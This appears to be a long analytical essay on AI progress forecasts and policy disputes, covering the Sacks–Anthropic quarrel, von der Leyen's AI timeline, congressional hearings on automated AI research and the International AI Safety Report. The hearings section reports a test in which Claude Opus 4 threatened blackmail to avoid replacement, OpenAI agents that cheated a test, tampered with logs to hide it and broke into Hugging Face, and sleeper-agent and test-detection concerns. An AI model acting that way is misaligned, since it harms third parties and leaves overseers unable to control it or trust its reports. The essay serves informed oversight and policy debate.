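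Strong competition may not make a takeoff safer. If Aschenbrenner was right that only a developer with a long lead can risk pausing, the close race Sacks praised would make it hard for any company to slow down. But competition does reduce the danger Sacks cared about most, that a single company would control the technology. METR had a similar fear about whoever controlled an AI workforce.

### The October dispute with Anthropic

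In October, Sacks shifted his criticism from the forecasts to the people making them. On October 13, Anthropic's co-founder and policy chief, Jack Clark, published a short essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". He thought too many people were pretending that AI could not threaten humanity, according to Axios' *New AI battle*, and he called AI a "real and mysterious creature". Sacks replied the next day that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as quoted in Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025).

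Regulatory capture happens when companies shape regulation to their own advantage, for instance by supporting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Vance had raised the same suspicion in Paris without naming a company.

The accusation grew out of a fight over state AI laws. The White House had supported a ten-year moratorium on them because it thought 50 different sets of rules would slow innovation. Anthropic called the moratorium "too blunt" and, after it failed in Congress, endorsed a major AI bill in California. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would prefer one federal standard, but the company was unwilling to wait for Congress to pass it.

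Amodei answered on 21 October with a long statement against what he called "inaccurate claims", Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025) reported. He emphasized how much he and the administration agreed on, citing Anthropic's federal contracts, its support for the action plan and its hiring of former Trump officials, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash*. He also quoted Vance's recent remark that AI would probably both help and hurt people. Sacks had meanwhile added that Anthropic consistently presented itself as a "foe of the Trump administration".

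By then the two men were arguing about whether Anthropic was loyal, which is irrelevant to whether AI will soon do AI research. To support his charge of regulatory capture, Sacks needed to show that the rules Anthropic wanted would burden its competitors more than Anthropic itself. Axios judged that Anthropic's regulatory efforts would not help it gain influence in Trump's Washington, though they might help it recruit researchers who cared about safety.

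That cost is weak evidence of sincerity, and Anthropic was raising and spending billions to advance the technology it warned about. Axios raised a similar question about Sacks's motives, since he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy technology circles. Even if Sacks was right about Anthropic's motives, he would still have had to address METR's evidence, which did not depend on those motives.

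Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, took Anthropic's side in its quarrel with the Trump administration (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). In November, Sacks blamed public dislike of AI on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). At Davos in January 2026, he called American pessimism about AI a "self-inflicted injury" (Fortune, 2026).

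Amodei went to Washington on 4 December to repair relations, and met administration officials and senators from both parties. One thing he and Trump agreed on was the importance of winning the AI race, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025).

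## The European Commission president's forecast and the scientists who objected

On 20 May 2025, less than three months before Sacks dismissed the idea of a rapid takeoff, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen adopted one of the industry's shorter timelines. The Commission proposes EU laws and budgets and helps enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. In a speech at the Annual EU Budget Conference, she said that during the talks over the current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but "now we expect this to happen already next year".

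Von der Leyen was arguing for an EU budget that could respond to surprises. The EU plans its spending years ahead, and officials had designed the current budget in 2019 and 2020. They had committed 90% of it in advance, and the flexible part came to less than 4%. AI was her first example of a surprise, followed by storms, floods and heatwaves. Her argument would hold even if AI took until 2035 to reason like a person, rather than until "next year" as she said, because a forecast that moves by 15 years in so short a time is already a good reason not to commit money too early.

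She had been more careful in February, at the Paris summit where Vance spoke. There she said that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). By May she was saying "we" instead of "some", which presented the expectation as the Commission's own.

Von der Leyen did not define "human reasoning" in the budget speech. It could mean solving hard problems in logic or mathematics, which a model might do without being able to handle an unfamiliar situation at work. It could also mean thinking the way people do, whatever the results. "Approach" is vague too, since she did not say how close would count. She made no claim about the automation of AI research, which depends on much more than reasoning.

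### The evidence behind the sentence

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the documents behind the forecast. The Commission took about three months to answer, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). It cited professional knowledge in its departments and an analysis of the scientific literature, and it named four people. Three were company chiefs: Amodei of Anthropic, Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI developers use. The fourth was Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal computer scientist who has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in his field. *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) reported that the Commission also supplied quotations.

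The forecast therefore rested largely on the statements of three company chiefs, who all gain when investors and governments expect rapid progress. Bengio has no models or chips to sell, and he chairs the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment backed by many governments. His opinion deserved weight, but researchers disagree about timelines, and he can't speak for all of them.

Von der Leyen's "next year" may have come mainly from Amodei's forecast that AI would be smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027. If so, she claimed less than he did about what AI would be able to do, but kept only the earlier of his two years.

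The measurements that METR had sent the White House in March were better evidence of rapid progress in AI, though they didn't point to 2026 in particular.

The Commission's answer led to a second dispute because at least one link in it had come from ChatGPT. The ICCL complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions, that the Commission had not disclosed its use of generative AI in a public document. According to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*, a Commission spokesperson replied that staff used AI in their daily work but that "there is always human oversight".

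The link raises the possibility that someone looked for a source after the ICCL asked for one, in which case that source can't have been the basis for the speech. The link doesn't show that a chatbot produced the forecast.

### The open letter and the Commission's reply

On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter to von der Leyen from 73 scientists in Europe, the UK and North America, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). Within four days more than 200 academics had signed. The signers worked in cognitive science, psychology, ethics and sociology as well as computer science, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*. Two of the original signers sat on the UN's high-level advisory body on AI, according to a summary posted by saubeidl, *Scientists Challenge von der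 Leyen's AI Timeline Claims in Open Letter*.

The scientists asked von der Leyen to retract the statement, evaluate companies' marketing claims carefully and seek impartial scientific evidence. They described the executives' forecasts as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" (quoted in the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, 2025). They thought repeating such statements without independent checks damaged the EU's credibility and fed a speculative bubble.

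The scientists were also worried about the Commission's own staff, who have to judge what AI companies tell them while regulating those companies and buying from them. This is probably their most practical point, because an official who doubts a company's claim is in an awkward position if the president has already repeated it in a speech.

Some of the letter's other arguments were weaker. The signers named Amodei, Huang and Altman as the basis for the forecast but left out Bengio, which made the Commission's evidence look entirely commercial. They called the forecast "inaccurate" in November 2025, before the year it referred to had begun. They also contrasted the executives' statements with "formal proof", which nobody can give for a prediction about technology.

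Users of the forum Hacker News soon argued about the signers' motives too. Lapra listed 15 signers, including the cognitive scientists Olivia Guest and Iris van Rooij, and remarked sarcastically that they all stood to benefit from AI hype. Another user answered that many of the signers shared an ideology, and pointed to a paper by two of them on "decolonising" computational science. Ideology can bias judgment as money can, but neither the executives' shares nor the scientists' politics were evidence of what models would be able to do in 2026.

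A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI the next year. According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, the spokesperson said the claim was only that progress was "moving faster than older forecasts suggested", and that planning should not be tied to forecasts made five or ten years earlier. This claim was easier to support than von der Leyen's and would have served her budget argument just as well. But she had named a year, and the spokesperson neither defended nor withdrew it.

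The spokesperson had a point about "human-level", because some accounts had overstated the forecast. MLex summarized it as a claim that AI would reach human-level reasoning, but von der Leyen had said "approach". Combs described it as a statement about superintelligence, which von der Leyen had not mentioned.

### Whether the forecast changed policy

Two of the signers, Kris Shrishak, who works on technology at the ICCL, and Abeba Birhane, who runs an AI accountability laboratory at Trinity College Dublin, argued that forecasts like this one were already shaping EU policy. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) pointed out that the Commission, in its AI Continent plan, expected the next frontier models to bring "a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence". They also objected to an "AI first" policy, under which organizations should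 consider AI whenever they make strategic decisions, and to a plan to triple the EU's data center capacity in five to seven years. Data centers already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024.

The AGI passage is good evidence for their case because it puts a similar expectation into an official plan. The data center target is less convincing, because a government that expected no further progress might still want more computing power to run existing AI.

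Felix Bieker and Katherine Nolan argued more broadly in *European AI FOMO* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that fear of missing out on AI had pushed the Commission into deregulation. The Commission withdrew a proposed directive on liability for AI, and in November 2025 it proposed delaying parts of the AI Act and making it easier to train models on personal data. They presented von der Leyen's two speeches as the background to these decisions.

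But they also described another cause, two reports on Europe's competitiveness by the former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi. Draghi also called for a pause in applying the AI Act. Worry about falling behind the United States and China would explain the Commission's proposals even without a forecast that AI would soon approach human reasoning. Such a forecast doesn't clearly favor deregulation, since an official who expected near-human AI within a year could just as well have wanted the AI Act in force sooner.

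By June 2026 von der Leyen's more immediate problem was whether Europeans could use the best American models at all. US authorities had forced Anthropic to block access to its latest models over national security concerns. Hürriyet Daily News reported that she called for the two sides to be "strong partners in AI" at a G7 meeting in France on 17 June, which Amodei and other technology leaders attended.

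### Ben Buchanan and other officials

In March 2025 Ben Buchanan, who had been President Biden's adviser on AI, made a similar forecast in a New York Times interview with Ezra Klein titled "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". According to Marketing AI Institute's *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming (And We’re Not Ready)*, he thought AGI, meaning systems that can handle virtually any cognitive task a human can, would probably arrive during Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Lee (2025), in *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, gave the forecast as transformative AI before the end of the decade, which is a slightly later deadline.

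"Knows" is too strong a word for a forecast, even one by a former White House adviser. Klein said that people at AI companies and in government agencies had been telling him the same thing for months. Their agreement is some evidence for the forecast, but it would be weaker evidence if the officials got their opinions from the companies.

Buchanan's forecast was nevertheless clearer than von der Leyen's. He was speaking for himself, and he gave a definition and a period of about four years. People will therefore be able to assess the same claim in 2029, though they may disagree about whether AI can do virtually any cognitive task.

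The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, cited the interview to argue that the Biden and Trump administrations had both acted as "chief enabler" of American companies racing to build AGI, and that the prospect of AGI gave governments an excuse to neglect the effects of today's AI. This is only partly fair to Biden, whose October 2024 memorandum also asked for safety tests of frontier models.

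Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, went further than von der Leyen or Buchanan, saying that machines now "surpass humans in what previously made us unique: our intelligence". Shrishak and Birhane objected that he gave no evidence and that he endorsed Huang in the same speech. Vance had told the Paris summit just as confidently, and also without evidence, that AI would never replace human beings.

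### The forecast in hindsight

Von der Leyen presented a contested forecast as the Commission's expectation, without naming a source or explaining its most important phrase. When the Commission later named its sources, most were executives with a financial interest in the forecast. The Commission had an interest as well, because the forecast supported its request for a more flexible budget, and in the same speech von der Leyen proposed a fund that would invest in AI.

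Yet by December 2026 the forecast looks right for mathematics, and if anything too cautious. In June the theoretical physicist Robbert Dijkgraaf, a former Dutch education minister, said automated proofs and "machine-generated reasoning" had made mathematics one of the disciplines AI affected most. He was supporting a declaration on standards for AI in mathematics that had more than 2,300 signatories, according to Leiden University (2026). In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honors in mathematics, accepted that AI could now solve major problems (Terence Tao and colleagues, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). Solving such problems goes beyond approaching human reasoning, at least in mathematics.

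The medalists added that solving problems was only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. Someone who thinks human reasoning requires understanding could accept all the new proofs and still deny that AI had come close to human reasoning. Several of the letter's signers study how people think, so they may have read von der Leyen's phrase that way, and nothing in her speech supported another reading.

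AI's record in research is more mixed. OpenAI's agents still often needed a person to step in on longer tasks, and Claude seldom improved on a researcher's next step when that step was already strong. These shortcomings matter a great deal for whether AI can fully automate research, but they count less against the vaguer claim that AI would approach human reasoning. Many people who reason well would also need help with a long research task, or fail to improve on an expert's good idea.

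The scientists were therefore right to object to the sourcing, but on the most natural reading of the forecast they were wrong to call it inaccurate. The forecast's success does little to show that the executives were reliable sources, because people who always predict rapid progress will be right whenever progress is rapid, and a forecast this vague was easier to fulfill than most. Amodei's own prediction was much harder to fulfill, and its later date was still a year away.

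## What Congress asked about the claims in hearings

Members of Congress could question people from the AI companies in public. The automation of AI research came up in three hearings between June 2025 and September 2026. A member usually gets five minutes at a time for both questions and answers, and many members spend part of it on a speech.

### Jack Clark's forecast

On 25 June 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party heard three witnesses on why the United States had to lead in AI. One of them, Anthropic's policy chief Clark, testified that "powerful AI", which he compared to a country of geniuses in a data center, "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027" (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, transcript, 2025).

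He was less consistent when members questioned him. He told Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, that Anthropic expected "truly transformative technology" at the end of 2026, but told Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, that very powerful systems would arrive in "single-digit years", which could mean as late as 2034. No member asked him which timeline he meant or what evidence he had for the date. They asked instead about state laws, electricity, Chinese chips and jobs.

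The forecast strengthened the case for several things Anthropic wanted. Clark asked for tighter export controls on chips, more federal testing of models and faster adoption of AI by federal agencies, and he said the industry would need 50 gigawatts of power by 2027. Some of this would help Anthropic's business, but federal tests might also reveal embarrassing faults in its models. Because the forecast supported so many requests, members should have asked about its date at least once.

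Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, came closest to asking what Clark's timeline for powerful AI implied. He asked whether some high-risk uses of AI should require third-party checks. Clark thought it was too early to require them, because government and industry first had to agree on the tests. Khanna followed up twice, asking who would design the tests and by when. Clark said that ideally they would be ready within a year, before powerful AI arrived, and Khanna moved on to unemployment. On Clark's timeline, that schedule would have left Congress about six months to decide whether to make the tests mandatory.

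### Two races and a planned bill

Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told the committee that the United States was in two races. The first was an ordinary contest with China to gain economic, military and diplomatic advantage through AI. The second was the race toward superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such a system no matter which country built it.

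The two races call for different policies. To win the commercial race, Beall wanted faster deployment, less regulation and better protection against theft. To prepare for superintelligence, he asked Congress for a classified program to measure the risks that people would lose control of AI or turn it into a weapon. He also wanted the government to consider a narrow dialogue with Beijing if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent. The Commission that had proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI the year before had treated the two races as one.

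Beall did not explain how to move quickly in one race and carefully in the other when both involve the same companies, chips and models. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, soon treated the two races as one again, calling for the pursuit of AI dominance with "the fierce urgency of the Manhattan Project". Clark replied that the comparison was partly wrong because private companies had created frontier AI.

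Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* to illustrate the danger of losing control of AI. He said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be "aligned with human values" and to comply with the laws that apply to people. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the blogger thezvi agreed that this was common sense but pointed out that nobody knew how to ensure either thing. Until someone invented a way to check compliance, such a law would either be unenforceable or amount to a ban on AGI.

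Krishnamoorthi also said that AI should not be released until people knew it was safe. That rule would come too late for automated research, which a company can do with a model it has never released.

### Nathaniel Moran's question

Moran, a Texas Republican, raised automated research directly near the end of the hearing. He said he understood that AI systems would soon be able to do their own research and development, sometimes in ways people could not control. He asked Clark how the United States could "best harness automated AI research and development" while keeping Chinese systems from gaining the same ability. Moran was asking about an advantage as much as a threat, though the blogger thezvi described the question as one about strategic surprise, a phrase Moran did not use.

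Clark called automated research "a fundamental opportunity and challenge". He wanted the intelligence agencies to find out urgently how advanced Chinese AI was and whether it could do AI research, and he wanted the government to work with American companies to understand the risks. Earlier he had described a test in which Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a role at a fictional company and let it discover that an executive planned to replace it. In some runs the model threatened to reveal the executive's affair. Clark told Moran that nobody would want an AI system to design its own successor if it occasionally tried blackmail, so a country that neglected the safety of automated research would lose the race.

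Moran put the same question to Beall and also asked where the red line was that the Chinese must not cross. Beall said the danger started once an AGI-level system could "take control of its own destiny" and build its successors. He said the government had to be involved in testing at that point, with staff who understood what was happening. Moran agreed that this was a critical red line and repeated that the United States had to win.

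thezvi thought this was a good question that got a real answer. It did get a clear statement of the danger, but very little information. Clark recommended finding out whether Chinese models could do AI research without saying how much of it his own company's models did. Anthropic published figures on that a year later. In June 2025 nobody asked for them.

Beall's red line also comes late, because research could speed up a lot before any system can build its own successors. And if the danger is that people lose control of a system that builds its successors, the line has to apply to American systems as well as Chinese ones.

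The harshest criticism in thezvi's post was that Clark kept "holding back key information" and reassuring members when he should have alarmed them. One exchange supports this. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether the blackmail test should worry him, and Clark said no, because AI companies did this kind of research and published it. His reason was weak, since publishing a fault doesn't fix it. Clark was more candid when Dunn next asked whether Chinese AI could behave one way for months and then another. He said such "sleeper agents" were possible and very hard to detect, and Dunn replied, "I am not sure I feel a lot better". Clark had also brought up the blackmail result himself in his opening statement, which suggests he wasn't trying to hide the problem.

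### "AI creating its own AI"

Automated research came up again on 17 September 2025, at a House Oversight subcommittee hearing on the future of AI. This time a witness, Samuel Hammond, raised it. He was chief economist of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. None of the three witnesses worked for an AI developer.

In the House Oversight Committee's transcript *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), Hammond cites METR's measurements that the length of tasks AI agents can do was doubling every four to seven months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 could handle tasks that took an engineer two hours and 17 minutes. Two more doublings, over eight to 14 months, would let agents handle tasks that take a full working day. He expected AI built for AI research to create "the glimmers of a self-improving feedback loop".

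Hammond said Congress should expect at least a sudden leap in the power and efficiency of the leading models once AI was better at AI research than the best people. He was less sure where the process would stop, saying that it might stall for lack of chips, data or energy, or that the field might be one or two breakthroughs from systems that could keep learning without limit. He described the uncertainty about that limit fairly, but he was more confident of the leap than the evidence allowed, given the disagreement among experts that CSET described a few months later.

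Hammond cited Clark's June testimony for a date. He reported it accurately, but a second committee had now heard a company's forecast from an independent witness, still without any supporting evidence.

The subcommittee's chair, Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, asked Hammond about Elon Musk's prediction of a "singularity" as early as 2026. Hammond said the word could mean the point at which AI systems build their own successors. He called 2026 "a pretty aggressive expectation" but thought something like it would happen within the decade. Mace said people in the industry had told her it was 1,000 or 2,000 days away, which would be mid-2028 or early 2031. She asked what it would take to reach the point "where AI is creating its own AI".

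Hammond leaned toward another date, 2029, the year in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted human-level AI. That is a different milestone from automated AI research, which AI might achieve before it could match people at everything else. Hammond did not say what still had to be invented. When Mace asked about his biggest concern, he named losing control of the systems or of their spread. Mace then moved on to hackers and medical records.

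A few minutes later John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, told Hammond, "you said you think singularity, based on your experience, will be 2026". Hammond had said nearly the opposite, but nobody corrected McGuire because he moved on immediately to ask the other two witnesses for their dates. Both expected the singularity to take longer. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution thought the idea was still somewhat hypothetical.

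Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, read out a 1960s passage about an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design better machines, and asked for recent examples of AI improving itself. Hammond said that engineers at AI companies now left much of their coding to AI, and that Google's AlphaEvolve system had written an algorithm that beat a decades-old mathematical result. Both examples show AI doing skilled technical work, though not a model building a better successor. Burlison put an article about AlphaEvolve into the record and turned to jobs.

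Three of the six members present asked about automated research, a larger share than in June. In the subcommittee's second round of questions, members asked about smuggled chips, Taiwan, privacy and employment, but not about automated research.

### The Hugging Face break-in

By September 2026, members of Congress had a real incident to ask about. In July, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 helped break into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. Chris Painter, METR's president, gave these figures to the Senate (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

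The agents had worked out how to cheat on the test, then spent days trying to conceal it, partly by interfering with logs. Painter described the break-in as an "offshoot" of that larger effort. According to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the agents had roamed the internet unchecked for four days.

The incident is better evidence about the danger of automating AI research than about how soon it will happen. It showed that agents could coordinate on a large scale, go beyond their assignment and try to hide their actions. Those would be serious faults in agents building the next model. But breaking into a website doesn't show that the agents could do good research.

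In August, House Democrats asked for sworn testimony from the heads of the AI companies. Testifying under oath would expose executives to perjury charges if they lied about how much research AI already does, but not if their forecasts turned out wrong.

In September, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, sent Altman 16 questions and asked for a wide range of internal records, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). He called it "reckless" that OpenAI had not acted more drastically once its researchers knew what the agents were doing, and he objected that the company had redacted important details from its report. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) described separate queries from Republicans and Democrats.

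Hawley's letter also cited three Anthropic researchers who had publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, noted that Hawley was using such warnings to bolster his inquiry. The warnings explain why he thought the inquiry was urgent, but they have no bearing on whether OpenAI mishandled the test in July. The internal records are relevant to that question and might also show how closely the company supervised its agents.

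Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, arranged a private, hour-long briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September about what he called the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. The planned speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field and now one of its best-known critics; Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the break-in. Stan (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that no one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was on the program.

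Senators may ask franker questions in private because clips of them won't appear on television. But the public can't see whether anyone challenged the three speakers, who were all there to talk about danger. A week later, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence, as PBS News reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

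### Daniel Kokotajlo's testimony

Hawley held his public hearing on 30 September. He said he had invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI replied that the invitation had arrived only the Friday before, and that it had held dozens of meetings in recent weeks with members of both parties, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Five days is short notice for a chief executive, but private meetings are a poor substitute for testimony because nobody else can check what the company told each member.

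The fullest account of automated research came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. He resigned from OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. In his opening statement, published in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he said that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing toward superintelligence and planned to get there by automating AI research. He said AI already wrote almost all their code, and the companies were starting to train it to do the whole research process. He guessed they had about a 50% chance of succeeding by the end of 2028.

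Kokotajlo called this a personal guess and gave no calculation for it in his five minutes. His forecast is still more useful than Clark's, because he said how likely he thought the event was. It was also less optimistic about the technology than OpenAI's schedule. If OpenAI's "true automated AI researcher" means a system that does the whole process, then by his estimate the company was more likely than not to miss its March 2028 target. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, told the senators that leading companies "could" have fully automated researchers within two years, a wording compatible with almost any probability.

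Kokotajlo spoke more about how automation would affect human control. He said people at these companies now manage AI workers, but if research were fully automated, they would be more like the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AI and would depend on explanations written by AI to know what was going on. He quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

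He also expected faults to become harder to notice. Models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, so good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. The OpenAI agents apparently had reasonable scores on such tests before July. Researchers are losing the ability to follow a model's thinking by reading its written reasoning. Models are also becoming so good at hacking that they might hide the evidence of what they did.

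Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Hobbhahn how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months", Hobbhahn said, meaning that it had already happened. Researchers studying an OpenAI model the year before had seen written reasoning that was partly not in English and that they could not fully understand. Hobbhahn added that there was no reliable technical solution yet.

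Kokotajlo wanted the companies to be much more open and to use less of their computing power for AI research. By recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each used about half of theirs for it. He argued that cutting this share to 10% would slow the race considerably and leave more computing power for safety work and customers.

The proposal makes sense if research is limited mainly by experiments, because a lab with a fifth of the computing power can run far fewer of them. It is hard to say how much this would slow progress, since researchers would presumably drop their least promising experiments first. The limit would also give companies a reason to relabel research as something else, so the government could not enforce it without the openness he asked for. To test whether the companies meant what they had said about slowing down, he suggested checking whether their progress toward automating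 research visibly slowed.

Hawley was more interested in who should pay for damage. He announced a bill to make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and summarized the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it". Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, supported strict liability when agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a developer would owe damages without anyone having to prove it was at fault.

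Liability would give companies a reason to be careful with agents that can reach other people's computers. It would do less about a company that automates its own research, at least at first, because nobody outside the company would have suffered damage they could sue over. Nobody can sue over a fault they haven't noticed, either, and Kokotajlo feared that people might not notice one until it was too late.

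### The argument about China

In both June 2025 and September 2026, members asked whether caution would let China win. In June, Representative Johnson suggested to Clark that safety and speed were in conflict. Clark said Anthropic had not seen a tradeoff so far, and compared AI to cars, which sold better once they had seat belts and airbags. Thomas Mahnken, a defense strategist and the third witness, said too much emphasis on safety could "absolutely" slow the country down.

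Clark's comparison works for products, because a business will pay more for a model that doesn't leak its data. It works less well for research inside a company, where no customer rewards the developer for going slowly.

By September 2026, members of Congress were asking whether to slow down at all. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause", said Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, had a similar worry and said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place". Gallego doubted that China, which restricts the internet and social media so severely, would let rogue agents operate unchecked in its economy.

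Gallego made a good point about agents that Chinese companies release, but Beijing could restrict those agents tightly and still push ahead with automated research in a few closed laboratories. Ernst was predicting what a foreign government would do, and she offered as little evidence as the companies did for their claims.

Beall had suggested a way around the problem in June 2025. He told LaHood that the two countries' relative speed mattered, so the United States could protect its lead by slowing China down. If controls on chip exports held Chinese developers back, American companies could be somewhat more cautious without losing that lead. This approach depends on the controls working, and Beall cited an estimate that smugglers had brought 100,000 advanced chips into China the year before.

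The disagreement did not split neatly along party lines. Roll Call reported that Hawley's call for new rules put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, while most of the other Republicans on the subcommittee stressed competition with China. Democrats wanted mandatory standards, although Peters shared the worry about falling behind. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that broader talks between the parties on AI safety had stalled by the day before the hearing.

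### Why the hearings produced so little data

Only one of the eleven people who testified at the three hearings worked for a frontier developer. The independent witnesses were freer to criticize, but most of what they knew came from what the companies had published or agreed to show them. Painter's evidence was detailed because METR had been inside OpenAI, but Kokotajlo said METR had been given only six days there and could look at only one of several incidents. He compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other dinosaurs that had escaped.

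Clark could have given members a view from inside an AI company, but they spent much of their time with him on other subjects, partly because of the five-minute limit. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked one of the best questions of the June hearing, which was whether a loss of control in any country, including the United States, could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. She asked it last, after questions about agency budgets and infrastructure, and had to request written answers, which the published transcript does not include.

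In the two House hearings, nobody asked METR's question from March 2025 about how much of its research a company had automated. Members could have usefully put it to a company witness without settling when AI would automate research, and the witness could have answered or declined to in public.

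## How international scientific assessments treated the forecasts

Governments could also consult the International AI Safety Report, a scientific reference work on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do a wide variety of tasks. The countries at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, agreed to support the project. Yoshua Bengio has chaired it from the start, and the European Commission later named him as a source for its forecast.

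An interim version of the International AI Safety Report came out in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. Two shorter updates followed in October and November 2025, and a second full report in February 2026.

### Who writes it and who can change it

More than 30 writers produced the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists checked the early drafts. A combined draft then went to senior advisers, companies, civil society groups and a panel of experts nominated by governments and international bodies. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers decided what to do with it. Governments therefore had less power over this text than they have over the summaries of the UN's climate panel, which they approve line by line.

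Panel members could have their remaining objections printed in the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, Fox and colleagues, 2024). It includes objections from only one member, Ireland's Ciarán Seoighe, who found the tone excessively negative and thought this might weaken the report's effect on policymakers.

The reports recommend no policies. The interim report argued that policymakers have to decide how to balance AI's risks against its benefits, and how cautious to be when a risk is ambiguous. Leaving out recommendations probably also makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to support the same text. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Fox and colleagues, 2025) lists nominees from 30 countries, including China and the United States. A year later the United States was the only one of the 30 missing from the list,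 although many people at American institutions still worked on the report.

Bengio kept companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, but let them review drafts of the full editions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed drafts in 2025, and OpenAI joined them in 2026. Company research has counted as evidence throughout. The interim report favored sources that explained their methods, discussed objections and acknowledged their limits, which a chief executive's prediction in an interview rarely does. The discussion of automated AI research relied on experiments, trends and surveys of forecasters, and never on a company's target date.

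### What the editions said about automated research

In May 2024 Bengio and colleagues wrote one short paragraph about automating AI research. They wrote that general-purpose AI "might be deployed to automate and accelerate AI R&D", but gave no date or probability. As evidence, they listed ways developers already used language models, such as writing code, improving prompts and choosing training data. They also named automated AI research among several abilities that could greatly increase the risk of losing control of AI, and called these abilities "currently limited". Aschenbrenner published his much bolder forecast a month later.

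The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 changed the interim report's "might be deployed" to "increasingly deployed", but called the effect on the pace of progress "understudied". It could now cite a direct test, in which AI agents and expert engineers attempted research engineering problems from METR's RE-Bench. The agents did better when both had two hours or less, and the engineers did better when both had eight.

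In the main text, Bengio and colleagues describe this as a difference between shorter and longer tasks, but their chart compares time limits. With a two-hour limit, an agent may win simply by starting faster than an engineer who is still reading the code. The eight-hour result suggests that people made better use of the extra time, and research projects usually last much longer than eight hours.

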